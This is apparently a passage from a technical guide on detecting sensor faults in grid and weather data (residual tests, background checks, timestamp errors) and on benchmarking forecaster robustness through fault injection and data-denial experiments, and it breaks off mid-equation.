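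A solar farm's midday reading of zero may be a measurement fault or a real loss of output, and the sun's position can't show which. McArdle (2025), in *Wellington North Solar Farm offline in ST PASA data*, reported that the same farm appeared as offline in AEMO's short-term supply outlook from 6 December 2025 after a grassfire. A rule that treated every midday zero as a fault would have replaced a correct reading with an estimate of normal summer output. Distinguishing the two requires a separate signal, such as the farm's declared availability or its grid connection status.

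### Agreement with neighbouring sensors

A biased thermometer can pass all the tests described so far, because its readings are recent, varied and within range. Comparing it with others nearby may expose the bias. A simple test compares the station's reading with the median of several neighbours, corrects for the usual difference between the two, and raises an alarm if the remaining gap is too large. The median is useful because one bad neighbour barely changes it.

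Such a check can also find channels connected to the wrong name, as happened with 81 Powerlink data points in 2023. It is less good at finding faults that neighbours share. When a forecast provider set 34 wind and solar plants to zero in August 2025, those plants would have agreed perfectly with one another. Comparing them with nearby plants that used other providers would have revealed the fault at once, so neighbours should be chosen by data supplier as well as location. Extra copies of one reading can mislead in the same way, and the documentation of the HIRLAM weather model includes a step that removes duplicate aircraft reports.

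If a region has only one station, its readings can't be compared with those of a neighbour. AEMO's demand forecasts, for example, had only one reference location for northern Tasmania. Comparison with a more distant station might still reveal a gross error.

Real local differences in weather cause false alarms. A sea breeze can cool a coastal station while an inland one stays hot, and a cool change reaches some suburbs before others. Rejecting readings from the first station to cool would remove the earliest evidence of the change, which demand forecasters need most.

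### Testing meters against the network equations

Readings from a power grid can be compared more strictly because electricity obeys physical laws. The power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, apart from losses. *State estimation* calculates the voltages and flows that best fit all the meter readings at once. If the readings are good, each one will lie close to its fitted value. The difference between the two is called the *residual*.

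The chi-square test combines all the residuals into one number:

J = Σ ( (z_i − ẑ_i) / s_i )²

Here z_i is a reading, ẑ_i is its fitted value, and s_i is the meter's typical error. With m readings and n unknown quantities, J should follow a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, provided the errors are normally distributed and the network model is correct. If J is far larger than expected from that distribution, at least one reading is probably bad.

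Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out. Losses are negligible and each meter has a normal error of 2 MW. The true flows are 100 MW in, and 60 MW and 40 MW out, but the meters read 100, 45 and 40 MW, which leaves 15 MW unaccounted for. The best fit splits this gap equally, giving each meter a residual of 5 MW, so J = 3 × (5/2)² = 18.75. With good meters, J would exceed 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the test correctly raises an alarm.

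To find which meter is wrong, the software calculates a *normalised residual* for each reading:

r_i = |z_i − ẑ_i| / √Ω_ii

Ω_ii is the variance that the residual r_i would have if every meter were working normally. In matrix form, Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ, where R contains the meters' error variances and H describes how each reading depends on the unknown quantities. A common limit for the normalized residual, |r_i|/√Ω_ii, is 3, and the reading with the largest value above that limit is the suspect.

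With only three meters, all three normalised residuals are 4.3. The test detects an error but can't identify the faulty meter, since an error in any one of them could explain the gap. If a second meter is added at the far end of the line with the faulty meter, and it reads 60 MW, the normalised residuals become 5.8 for the bad meter, 3.9 for the new one and 2.4 for each of the other two. The new meter's residual is above 3 even though its reading is exactly right, because the bad reading has pulled the fit away from it. The software should therefore remove only the reading with the largest residual and then repeat the calculation. Here the three remaining readings agree perfectly.

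Redundancy therefore determines what this test can find. If a quantity has only one meter and nothing else constrains it, the fit matches that meter exactly, so the residual is always zero, even when the reading is wrong. Several bad readings that agree with one another can also make a good meter look wrong. If the network model shows a switch as closed when it is open, correct readings will also fail the test. Each false alarm removes a working meter, which leaves less redundancy for finding the next fault.

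Residual tests also miss a complete freeze, which is a more serious gap. If every meter in a region stops updating at the same moment, the old readings still satisfy the network equations, because they did so when they were new. J therefore stays low even as real demand changes, so the residual tests cannot replace the check on the age of readings.

### Comparing observations with a short forecast

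Weather services have no exact balance to test against, so they compare each observation with the short forecast that they already use in data assimilation. If o is the observation and b is the forecast (*background* in the field's terminology), the test is

z = |o − b| / √(s_o² + s_b²)

where s_o and s_b are the standard deviations of their errors. Dividing by the combined error means that a station with a poor instrument, or a place where forecasts are usually bad, gets more room. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent.

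For example, a sensor might read 27 °C when the forecast is 20 °C, with s_o = 1 and s_b = 1.5. The difference is 7 degrees and the combined error is √(1 + 2.25), about 1.8, so z is about 3.9. If errors are normally distributed, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 readings. A service with a limit of 3 would reject the reading.

ECMWF uses the same test in squared form. Its software divides the squared difference by the squared background error and compares the result with the expected value, 1 + s_o²/s_b², times a preset multiple. In the example, the result is about 21.8 and the expected value is about 1.44, a ratio of about 15, which is 3.9 squared. The software then gives the observation a flag from 0 (correct) to 3 (incorrect), with "probably correct" and "probably incorrect" in between. It flags each observation separately before removing duplicates and thinning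 dense data, so that a bad report can't displace a good one nearby.

Limits are comparable between systems only if the systems use the same denominator. JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters* describes filters that divide by the observation error alone or, optionally, by the background error alone. For the 27 °C reading, these denominators would give 7 and 4.7, respectively, instead of 3.9.

This test can reject a correct reading when the forecast is wrong. The usual value of s_b reflects typical forecast errors, but errors are much larger when a front is moving quickly or a storm is deepening. If the forecast has a warm front arriving two hours too late, a station may well read 27 °C while the forecast still has 20 °C. The reading looks wrong because it reflects the front's arrival, which the forecast does not yet show. If s_b were set to a realistic error for that day, say 4 °C, z would be only 1.7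 and the reading would pass.

One remedy is to let s_b vary with the weather. ECMWF has done this for some background errors since 2011, using an ensemble of parallel analyses, according to a second volume of its *IFS Documentation* (2026). When the ensemble members differ more, the estimated error rises and the test becomes looser. But if all the members miss the front, they differ too little there and s_b stays too small. The European weather-modelling consortium COSMO described a different adjustment in 2000. Its rejection limit for surface pressure depended on the time gap between the observation and the model, and on the recent pressure change if the station reported one.

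Another remedy is to reduce the weight of a doubtful observation instead of discarding it. One of JCSDA's sample filters doubles the assumed error of wind readings that differ too much from the forecast. Applied to the temperature example, the assimilation rule described earlier gives these results:

| Treatment of the 27 °C reading | Analysis | Error if 27 °C is right | Error if 20 °C is right |
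|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 24.8 °C | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Double its assumed error | 22.5 °C | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Reject it | 20.0 °C | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the error is never the best choice in this table, but it avoids the worst outcome in both columns. ECMWF does something similar for conventional observations, such as those from weather stations and balloons. Since 2009 it has used a Huber norm, a penalty that grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones. An observation beyond the changeover between the two gets less weight, reduced to roughly the changeover value divided by z. If the changeover were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the 27 °C reading would keep about half its normal weight. ECMWF recalculates these weights as the analysis improves, so an observation that at first looked wrong can regain influence if others nearby agree with it.

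Detecting small persistent errors takes a longer record. A thermometer that reads 1 °C too warm has little effect on z for a single reading, but the average of 100 independent differences between readings and forecasts has a standard error of only 0.18 °C, which makes the bias obvious. ECMWF keeps a monthly list of stations that have recently been too noisy or too biased compared with its forecasts, and its software excludes them before testing individual readings. However, a forecast that is always too cold in one valley will make a good thermometer there look biased. If a station strongly influences the analysis, a slow drift in its readings may also shift the forecast, so that the two continue to agree.

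Operators can apply the same reasoning to generation. WattClarity's *Aggregate Dispatch Error by Fuel Type for Tuesday 15th September 2026* (2026) links to an article on an apparent 14-hour run of dispatch error, the gap between target and output, at Macarthur Wind Farm in Victoria. A gap that lasts for 168 five-minute intervals is hard to attribute to chance. WattClarity tentatively suspected a fault in AEMO's wind forecasting system, but this kind of test can't show by itself whether the forecast, the meter or the wind farm is at fault.

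### Learned detectors and false alarms

A learned fault detector replaces the physical model with a network trained on normal data. One common design predicts each channel from the others and raises an alarm when the measurement is too far from the prediction. It can learn relations that nobody has written down, such as how a wind farm's output usually follows the wind speed at another farm 50 km away. It also has the same weakness as the weather check. It can flag a heatwave unlike any in the training data as a fault, and it can miss a fault that was present throughout training.

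Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector because faults are rare. Suppose a control room receives 288,000 readings a day, from 1,000 channels reporting every five minutes, and one reading in 1,000 is faulty. A detector that catches 90% of the faulty readings and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones is about 99% accurate. It would raise roughly 260 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones every day, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Simple tests also raise many false alarms. With ideal normal errors, a limit of 3 on a normalised difference would produce around 780 a day in this control room.

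Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row reduces false alarms but increases the *detection delay*, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs the false alarm rate and the delay from the same test, preferably as false alarms per channel per day and minutes of delay for each type of fault. A detector may find a spike within one reading but take weeks to find a drift, and an average over all faults hides this difference. Faults that researchers insert into clean data are usually tidier than real ones, so these tests are better for ranking detectors than for predicting how many alarms a control room will get.

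Storing the reason for each rejection also helps. ECMWF records it next to the observation. If one rule rejects many stations during every storm, staff can find that pattern later and change that rule's limit.

### Correct readings at the wrong time

A reading can be accurate and still mislead the model because it carries the wrong time. If demand is rising by 40 MW a minute and the readings are 15 minutes out, the error is

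40 MW per minute × 15 minutes = 600 MW

A timing fault leaves every value in the series correct, so the series passes range, rate and frozen-value checks. The resulting error is zero when demand is flat and has opposite signs for rising and falling demand, so it may nearly cancel in a daily average.

Misreading what a timestamp refers to can easily shift data by 15 minutes or more. A half-hourly average marked 14:00 may cover the half-hour before or after 14:00, and confusing the two moves the data by 30 minutes. Even with the right label, the average describes the middle of the interval, not its end. On a steady ramp of 40 MW a minute, treating the average as the demand at the end of the half-hour gives the 600 MW error above. Dispatch intervals in eastern Australia are labelled by their end time. *Two bouts of >2 hours of Non-Conformance at Aldoga Solar Farm* (McArdle, 2025) describes a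 constraint that applied from 14:05 for the 14:10 interval. Someone who took 14:10 as the start of the interval would place the constraint five minutes late.

Daylight saving causes larger errors. The eastern Australian market runs on standard time all year, but clocks in Sydney and Melbourne move forward in summer. If a weather feed uses local time and the software expects market time, the temperatures will be an hour out from October to April. In local time, the day the clocks go forward has 23 hours and the day they go back has 25. One hour occurs twice on the longer day, and software that stores readings by local time may overwrite the first set with the second. Storing all readings in a time standard without daylight saving avoids this, and counting the readings on each changeover day will show whether a supplier has done so.

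Clock errors usually start small. A clock that gains two seconds a day takes about 15 months to run 15 minutes fast. Recording the arrival time as well as the measurement time makes some of these errors easy to find, because a reading that arrives before its timestamp must come from a fast clock. A slow clock is harder to tell apart from a slow link, because both make readings look old on arrival.

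*Cross-correlation* can find a constant shift without relying on the clocks at all. It needs a reference series with reliable times, such as a nearby channel. The software slides one series past the other, calculates the correlation at each shift k, and looks for the highest value:

r(k) = correlation of x(t) with y(t + k)

A delay is usually easier to find by comparing the changes from one reading to the next than by comparing the readings themselves. Two demand series with the same daily rise and fall correlate well over a wide range of shifts, so the peak correlation is hard to locate. Suppose the reference changes by 0, 10, 40, 10, 0, 0 and 0 MW over seven five-minute steps, while the suspect channel changes by 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 40 and 10 MW. Without scaling, the sum of the products of matching changes is 0 with no shift, 800 with a shift of two steps, 1,800 with three and 800 with four.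 The peak at three steps means the suspect channel is 15 minutes late.

Real data is noisy, so the calculation needs many such movements, often several days of them. Flat overnight demand contributes almost nothing. A drifting clock or a variable delay smears the peak, though repeating the calculation each week can show the drift. A daylight-saving error appears as a sudden one-hour step on the date the clocks change. Some lags have physical causes. Buildings take time to heat up, so cooling demand lags temperature, and a weather front reaches one wind farm before another. Software that removed these delays would damage good data. It is safer to learn the usual lag between two channels and raise an alarm when it changes.

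Late data needs different treatment, because the timestamp is right but the reading missed the forecast it was for. The model can still use it in the next run if the software files it by time of measurement instead of time of arrival. Since the version of its forecasting system introduced in May 2026, ECMWF has repeated its screening at each stage of the main analysis, so that observations that arrive after the start can be used in the later stages. An operator who keeps only the completed archive cannot tell which readings were late. A test on that archive then gives the model data it would not have had at the time, which makes the forecast look better than it was.

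## Testing load and power forecasts with simulated sensor faults

A real outage can remove the readings needed to check the forecasts, as AEMO found in January 2021. A *fault-injection test* avoids this problem by using data from a period when the sensors were working. The tester damages a copy of the data and measures how much worse the forecasts become by comparing them with the original record.

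### Running a fault-injection test

The test needs a trained model and a stretch of data that played no part in its training. The tester cuts this data into windows, each with an input history and the true values that followed, and then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the intact histories and record the clean error.
2. Apply one fault to the histories, such as freezing the temperature channel for six hours.
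3. Run the same model on the damaged histories, without retraining it, and compare its forecasts with the same true values as before.
4. Repeat with other faults and severities.

The simulated fault should change only the input history. If the tester also froze the demand record that serves as the target, a model that repeated the frozen value would get a perfect score. The clean and faulty runs should use the same time windows. Otherwise, a fault tested on mild spring days could look harmless compared with the error on clean data from a heatwave.

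Testing one fault at a time shows which fault made the forecast worse. But real failures often disable many channels at once, so a grid operator should also test the loss of all data from one network company or forecast provider.

What a test measures also depends on where the tester inserts the fault. A fault in the raw data goes through the range checks and gap-filling software before reaching the model, so the test covers the whole system. Inserting the fault directly into the model's inputs tests the model alone. Running both versions shows how much the checks and gap-filling help.

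Temperature and recent demand are the obvious inputs to test in a load forecast. The tester should replace them with whatever the live system would substitute if they were missing, and report the rise in error in megawatts. A model retrained without temperature learns to get more out of the calendar and recent demand, so its error shows how much information temperature adds, but not how much worse the forecast gets when a model that relies on temperature loses it.

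### Clean error, degradation ratio and error under fault

Researchers usually report forecast errors as a mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. The *degradation ratio* compares this error with and without the fault, for the same model and test period:

degradation ratio = MSE_fault / MSE_clean

A ratio of 1 means the fault did not raise the mean squared error (MSE), and a ratio of 2 means the fault doubled it. The square root of the ratio gives the factor by which the typical error in megawatts grew, so a doubled MSE is a 41% rise in the typical error.

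The worst-case ratio is the largest ratio among all the faults tested. Averaging over faults can hide a serious weakness. If a model's MSE is 0.40 on clean data and 0.80, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.42 under four faults, the average ratio is only 1.3, even though the first fault doubles the error.

The ratio still isn't enough to choose a model, as three invented models show:

| Model | Clean MSE | MSE under its worst fault | Degradation ratio |
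|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

Model A has the lowest error on clean data, and B has the lowest absolute error under fault. C has the best ratio because it has little accuracy to lose, but its error is the largest with or without a fault. A model that ignored its inputs altogether would have a perfect ratio of 1.0.

The better choice between A and B depends on how often faults occur. If the worst fault is present for a fraction p of the time, A's average error is 0.40 + 0.40p and B's is 0.50 + 0.10p, so A is more accurate on average when the fault is present less than a third of the time. An operator might still prefer B, because a few very large errors can cost more than many small ones.

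A model's clean error is the same whichever fault is simulated, so the fault that gives the largest ratio of faulted to clean error also gives the largest absolute error. But the worst fault may differ between models, for example a frozen channel for model A and noise for model B. Someone preparing specifically for frozen channels should compare the two models' errors under that fault.

### SensorFault-Bench

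Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, applied this procedure to seven forecasters. Their test suite, SensorFault-Bench, uses four sets of hourly data:

- **Wind turbine:** 65 SCADA channels from one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm. The target is the turbine's power over the next 6 hours.
- **Transformer:** the public ETTh1 set, with the oil temperature of an electricity transformer and six measures of its load. The target is all seven channels over the next 96 hours.
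- **Air quality:** 12 pollution and weather channels from one station in Beijing. The target is fine-particle pollution over the next 6 hours.
- **Road traffic:** 862 sensors on freeways around San Francisco. The target is all 862 channels over the next 96 hours.

None of these is a region's electricity demand, so a load forecaster can't use the results to work out how many megawatts of error a failed thermometer would cause. The turbine and transformer are the closest to regional demand.

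Each forecaster received the previous 96 hours of every channel. Windmann and colleagues then damaged that history with one of eight faults. They set the strengths of drift, noise and spikes in standard deviations of the channel concerned, so that the same rules could apply to kilowatts and degrees:

| Fault | Change to the input history | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A constant amount added to every reading | 0.75 standard deviations |
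| Attenuation | Readings pulled towards the channel's average | A quarter of their true distance from it |
| Noise | A random error on every reading | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One reading jumps | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half of the history runs too slowly | 5 times too slow |
| Time compression | Half of the history runs too fast, then repeats the last value if it runs out of data | 10 times too fast |
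| Stuck sensor | A channel repeats an old reading | 95 of the 96 hours |
| Missing data | All channels repeat an old reading together | 48 of the 96 hours |

For the temperature channel in the earlier example, with an average of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 6 °C, the strongest drift would add 4.5 °C. Full attenuation would turn 38 °C into 23 °C, and the largest spike would add 45 °C. A range check would catch that spike in most climates, but the benchmark has no detection step, so the forecasters received every fault unfiltered. They also received no mask marking which values were real.

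For each window, the software drew a severity at random between 0 and 1. Severity controls the strength of the fault and, except for missing data, the number of channels it affects, up to half. On the turbine, noise at a severity of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and affects 17 of the 65 channels. The published ratios are averages over mild and severe cases, so the most severe cases can be much worse.

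The seven forecasters range from very simple to very large. SeasonalNaive repeats either the last value or the last day, and DLinear is a linear model. GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST are neural networks with different designs. Chronos-2 is a *foundation model*, trained beforehand on a large and varied collection of time series. Windmann and colleagues used it *zero-shot*, without training it on the four datasets. They chose the settings of the trained models only by their error on fault-free data, and tested every forecaster on 10,000 windows per dataset.

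These are the results for the two energy datasets. A forecaster that always predicted the average would score an MSE of about 1.

| Forecaster | Turbine: clean | Worst fault | Ratio | Transformer: clean | Worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.389 | 0.514 (noise) | 1.32 | 0.634 | 0.817 (missing) | 1.29 |
| DLinear | 0.340 | 0.428 (noise) | 1.26 | 0.438 | 0.548 (stuck) | 1.25 |
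| GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 (drift) | 1.06 | 0.664 | 0.707 (missing) | 1.06 |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.397 (noise) | 1.18 | 0.462 | 0.562 (stuck) | 1.22 |
| TSMixer | 0.353 | 0.443 (noise) | 1.26 | 0.475 | 0.555 (stuck) | 1.17 |
| PatchTST | 0.354 | 0.426 (drift) | 1.20 | 0.431 | 0.566 (stuck) | 1.31 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 0.466 (drift) | 1.16 | 0.496 | 0.718 (stuck) | 1.45 |

The other two datasets gave larger ratios:

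| Forecaster | Air quality: clean | Worst fault | Ratio | Traffic: clean | Worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.353 | 0.477 (noise) | 1.35 | 1.270 | 1.537 (missing) | 1.21 |
| DLinear | 0.329 | 0.536 (noise) | 1.63 | 0.684 | 0.806 (missing) | 1.18 |
| GRU | 0.281 | 0.352 (attenuation) | 1.25 | 0.726 | 0.932 (missing) | 1.28 |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 | 0.452 (noise) | 1.50 | 0.575 | 0.728 (missing) | 1.27 |
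| TSMixer | 0.359 | 0.414 (attenuation) | 1.15 | 0.631 | 0.814 (missing) | 1.29 |
| PatchTST | 0.338 | 0.465 (noise) | 1.38 | 0.453 | 0.759 (missing) | 1.68 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 | 0.429 (stuck) | 1.23 | 0.602 | 1.150 (stuck) | 1.91 |

Windmann and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare seven ways of making forecasters more tolerant of faults, a subject for a later section.

### Why the most accurate model often lost

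On three of the four datasets, the forecaster with the lowest error on clean data did not have the lowest error under its worst fault. The exception was air quality, where GRU had the lowest error in both cases.

On the turbine data, ModernTCN had the lowest clean error, at 0.336, but GRU was only 0.010 behind, a difference about as large as the statistical uncertainty. Under their worst faults, GRU had the lower error, at 0.368 compared with 0.397 for ModernTCN, and their 95% intervals did not overlap. The fault test therefore gave a fairly good reason to prefer GRU, despite its slightly higher clean error. When Windmann and colleagues retrained the models from two other random starting points, the same models led on each dataset in clean error, ratio and error under fault.

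GRU's results also show how the ratio can be misleading. GRU had the lowest ratio on the transformer data, 1.06, but its error on clean data, 0.664, was higher than SeasonalNaive's.

An accurate model may be more fragile because training on clean data rewards any pattern that reduces the error, including fine detail in the latest readings. If a model has learned to depend on this detail, its forecasts suffer more when the detail is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark measures outcomes and does not isolate their cause.

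Clean error can fail to separate a fragile model from a robust one. When Windmann and colleagues retrained PatchTST on the air quality data from a different starting point, its ratio rose from 1.38 to 3.46, while its clean error barely changed (0.338 and 0.333). They then compared 14 versions from the second run whose clean validation errors were within 3% of the best. Four of them shared a larger internal size and a faster learning rate. Their worst fault was spikes, with an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten had an average ratio of 1.33, and their worst fault was noise. The two groups had nearly the same average clean test error, at 0.340 and 0.336. Clean error therefore gave no warning of the difference, and selecting by it in this run meant choosing the most fragile of the 14 versions.

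Chronos-2 did poorly overall. On the turbine data it was less accurate than repeating the last value, and on air quality it was about as accurate. Its ratios on those two datasets were the second lowest, but apparently mostly because its forecasts were already inaccurate without faults. On the transformer and traffic data its clean errors were respectable, but its ratios were the highest of the seven models, and stuck sensors increased its errors most. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on a dataset must infer from context whether a flat line means a calm process or a broken sensor. They did not test this explanation, and their study included only one foundation model.

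In a second benchmark, *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on six datasets and reported that foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data came last once they added faults. However, two features of their design weaken this as evidence about broken sensors.

TS-Fault places each fault where it is likely to harm the forecast. The software scores stretches of the history by how close they are to a change in pattern or to the peak or trough of a cycle, how volatile they are, and how much the forecast changes when they are hidden. It then puts the fault in one of the highest-scoring stretches. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but real sensor faults are not targeted this way.

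The ranking of models on clean data held up when faults only corrupted readings for a time. It broke down under faults that imitate a lasting change in the system itself, and all the catastrophic failures occurred under faults of this kind. But Zhao and colleagues still scored these forecasts against the original future data, so a model that reacted to the apparent change would score badly, even though reacting might be right if the change were real. Windmann and colleagues left such faults out because no record exists of what would have followed.

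### Why the forecast target changed the worst fault

In SensorFault-Bench, wrong values degraded forecasts most on the turbine and air quality data, while stuck or missing readings did so on the transformer and traffic data. The datasets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to explain this, so Windmann and colleagues reran the transformer test with the same seven input channels but oil temperature as the only target. At 96 hours ahead, the worst fault changed from stuck or missing data to noise or attenuation for all seven forecasters. At 6 hours ahead, the same change occurred for six of them, while the worst fault for DLinear was attenuation with either target. Changing the horizon had much less effect.

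SeasonalNaive shows how this can happen, because the arithmetic is simple. It copies old readings into its forecast, so any noise in them goes straight into the error. If k(s) is the number of noisy channels at severity s, the benchmark's rules give

average MSE added by noise = ∫ s² × k(s)/7 ds ≈ 0.127

with s running from 0 to 1. This figure is the same whether the target is one channel or all seven. For oil temperature alone, 96 hours ahead, it raises the clean error of 0.132 to about 0.259, close to the 0.261 that Windmann and colleagues measured. For all seven channels it would raise 0.634 to about 0.761, but missing data did more harm, at 0.817. Presumably the load channels change faster than the oil temperature, so old readings are a poorer guide to them.

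The ratios for oil temperature were very large at 6 hours ahead, between 5.6 and 7.5. The latest reading is already a good predictor at that range, so errors on clean data were only about 0.02 and even moderate noise multiplied them. AEMO's five-minute demand forecast similarly starts from the latest demand reading. Load forecasters should expect high ratios at short horizons and check the error in megawatts before drawing conclusions.

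The placement of the faults probably contributed too. Noise, drift and attenuation cover the whole history, including the latest reading. The benchmark places gaps at random. A 24-hour gap has 72 possible positions in a 96-hour history, and only one of them includes the latest reading. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of gaps that have ended by the time of the forecast, whereas during a live outage the newest readings are missing. A version of the benchmark adapted for a control room should include some gaps that run up to the forecast time.

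### What public test data hide

The transformer series is one of a few public datasets that researchers often reuse. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) lists 13 standard tests for long-range forecasting, including four versions of this series, called ETT, and two other datasets, Electricity and Weather. *FiCoTS* (2025) describes ETT as two years of data from two Chinese counties, and Weather as 21 measurements taken every ten minutes throughout 2020. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) traces the Weather data to a single station in Germany.

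These series have few if any missing records, which is rare in real SCADA archives. *WindowMixer* (2024) lists 26,304 hourly records for each of Electricity's 321 channels, which is exactly three years including a leap day. Its two 15-minute ETT series have four times as many records as the hourly ones. Weather has 52,695 records, nine short of a full leap year, which could be due to gaps or a late start. However, having a value for every time step doesn't show that an instrument measured each one.

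Curators often fill gaps in ways that a live system can't copy. *Personalized Adapter for Large Meteorology Model on Devices* (2024) describes a collection of weather-station data in which the curators used linear interpolation to fill gaps and to replace outliers that they attributed to faulty equipment. Interpolation needs the first reading after the gap. Suppose a thermometer reads 34 °C at 1 pm, drops out, and returns at 3 pm with 22 °C after a cool change. The filled value for 2 pm is 28 °C, so a model forecasting from 2 pm receives information from the 3 pm reading.

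Other curators remove the worst channels or stations:

- For SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues looked for the longest stretches without a long gap in the target, and dropped turbine channels with gaps of more than 35 days. They filled what was left with the last good reading, which a live system can also do. Some of the gaps they filled were substantial, up to 24 hours in the air quality target and 13 hours 20 minutes in the turbine's power.
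- *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) used a longer series from a weather station in Jena, Germany. Its authors took one continuous six-month stretch and left out carbon dioxide because so many readings were missing.
- *WIND-Bench* (2026), a set of US wind observations, masks stations that differ too much from a weather model over a year, in order to exclude drifting and uncalibrated sensors. The limit for temperature is an average difference of 8 °C, so a thermometer that reads 3 °C too warm could well remain in the data.

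All of this is reasonable for comparing models under good conditions. But it means that a low error on such data is weak evidence of how a model will perform during a fault, and that the "clean" run in a fault-injection test may contain a few faults that were already in the data.

Placeholder values, which are common in weather records, are a more awkward defect because they can distort even the clean score. *Preparing Weather Data for Real-Time Building Energy Simulation* (2020), which used seven stations in Milan, marked both missing and abnormal readings with −999 and called this standard practice. It is unconfirmed whether the widely used Weather dataset contains values such as −9999, so anyone using it should count them in each channel before training.

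The effect depends on where the placeholders fall. Suppose a wind channel in a file of that size has an average of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, and the first 60% of the file is for training. Twenty values of −9999 in the training part would raise the calculated standard deviation to about 250 m/s. After scaling, a forecast error of 3 m/s would add 0.00014 to the squared error instead of 4. The channel would add almost nothing to the score, so every model would look better than it is.

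If the training data are clean and a single −9999 falls in the test period (the last 20%), that value is about 6,700 standard deviations from the mean, and its squared error is around 44 million. Averaged over 21 channels and more than 10,000 time steps, it still adds about 200 to an MSE that would normally be below 1, which hides real differences between models. Replacing placeholders with a missing-value marker before scaling, and leaving those points out of the score, avoids both problems.

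### Simulated severity and real faults

The main objection to SensorFault-Bench is that its fault severities were not measured in the field. Some of the limits are loosely based on reported faults. For example, published aerospace studies describe sensors that register only 0.3 to 0.7 of the true signal, and the benchmark's attenuation goes down to 0.25. The limits for timing faults are design choices with no such basis. Real thermometers do not fail at severities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an error of a given number of standard deviations may be trivial for one instrument and impossible for another.

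Windmann and colleagues accept this. They present the benchmark as a way to screen forecasters before testing them on faults recorded at a particular site, and write that its scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits". In their view, a high ratio means that a forecaster is sensitive to that kind of corruption, but a low ratio is reassuring only for the faults tested.

Screening is only useful if the ranking of models holds when the fault severities change. In a test with more mild faults, which lowered the average severity from a half to a third, the forecaster with the lowest ratio stayed the same on all four datasets, but the one with the lowest error under fault changed on two. On the turbine data, ModernTCN overtook GRU by a negligible 0.001 or so, and on the traffic data PatchTST overtook ModernTCN by a clearer 0.042. Reversing the direction of the drifts and spikes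 changed none of the leaders. The benchmark therefore seems fairly dependable for identifying fragile models, but less so for choosing between two good ones.

AEMO's incidents allow a rough comparison between the benchmark's settings and grid practice. The January 2021 outage lasted about an hour and the April 2023 outage in Victoria lasted more than 13 hours, while the benchmark's missing-data gaps average about 24 hours. The simulated gaps are therefore too long, but most of them end well before the forecast begins, which makes the test too mild in that respect.

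An operator can correct both in the software's settings, which control the range of severities and how often each occurs. An incident log can supply the lengths of past outages and the groups of channels that failed together. If a second copy of the readings survived an outage, the operator can replay the actual fault and compare the model's forecast with what customers used.

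## Testing weather forecasts by withholding observations

Weather services were using *data-denial experiments* to measure the effect of lost inputs long before learned models arrived. In these experiments, they rerun a forecasting system over a past period with some observations withheld and see how much worse it does. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, call this a traditional way of estimating what each kind of observation contributes.

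A data-denial experiment only removes readings that actually arrived, so researchers don't have to invent a fault severity as they would in a fault-injection test. However, it doesn't show what happens when an instrument still reports readings that are wrong.

### Running a data-denial experiment

The tester takes these steps:

1. Run the whole system over a past period with every observation. This is the control run.
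2. Repeat the run with one kind of observation withheld, such as all readings from one satellite instrument, and change nothing else.
3. Discard the first days of both runs, while the system settles.
4. Compare both runs with the same reference and calculate the change in error.

Researchers usually state the result as a percentage change in root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE used for load forecasts:

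change = (RMSE_denied − RMSE_control) / RMSE_control

A 10% rise in RMSE is therefore a degradation ratio of 1.21 in MSE terms.

The test period has to be long because skill varies with the weather and the season. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) ran each experiment for a year and ignored the first two days. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also scored a full year, after a ten-day start-up, and marked differences too small to distinguish from chance.

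Both teams used ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of past weather, as the reference in these experiments. ERA5 covers the whole globe, but it already contains many of the observations that a tester might withhold. If an instrument's error affects both ERA5 and the control run, the control run will look more accurate than it is, and withholding the instrument will look more harmful than it is. Observations that no system has used would be a fairer reference.

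A global average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in one region. Australia, for example, covers about 1.5% of the Earth's surface, so if errors were similar everywhere and then doubled over Australia alone, the global RMSE would rise by only about 2%. An electricity operator should therefore ask for results for its own region.

### How an earlier forecast cushions a loss

Data assimilation uses a short earlier forecast, called the background, which contains information from observations that arrived hours or days before. Losing an instrument therefore does not remove everything it contributed. Only some learned systems use a background, and this strongly affects what a denial experiment measures.

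A simple example shows the difference. Suppose two instruments measure the same temperature every six hours, each with a typical error of 1 °C, and then one of them fails. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, put the growth of forecast errors in the atmosphere at roughly a doubling per day. At that rate, the variance of the error (its square) grows by a factor of 1.41 in six hours. If the errors are independent and the system weights everything ideally, then

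1/A_new = 1/(1.41 × A_old) + n

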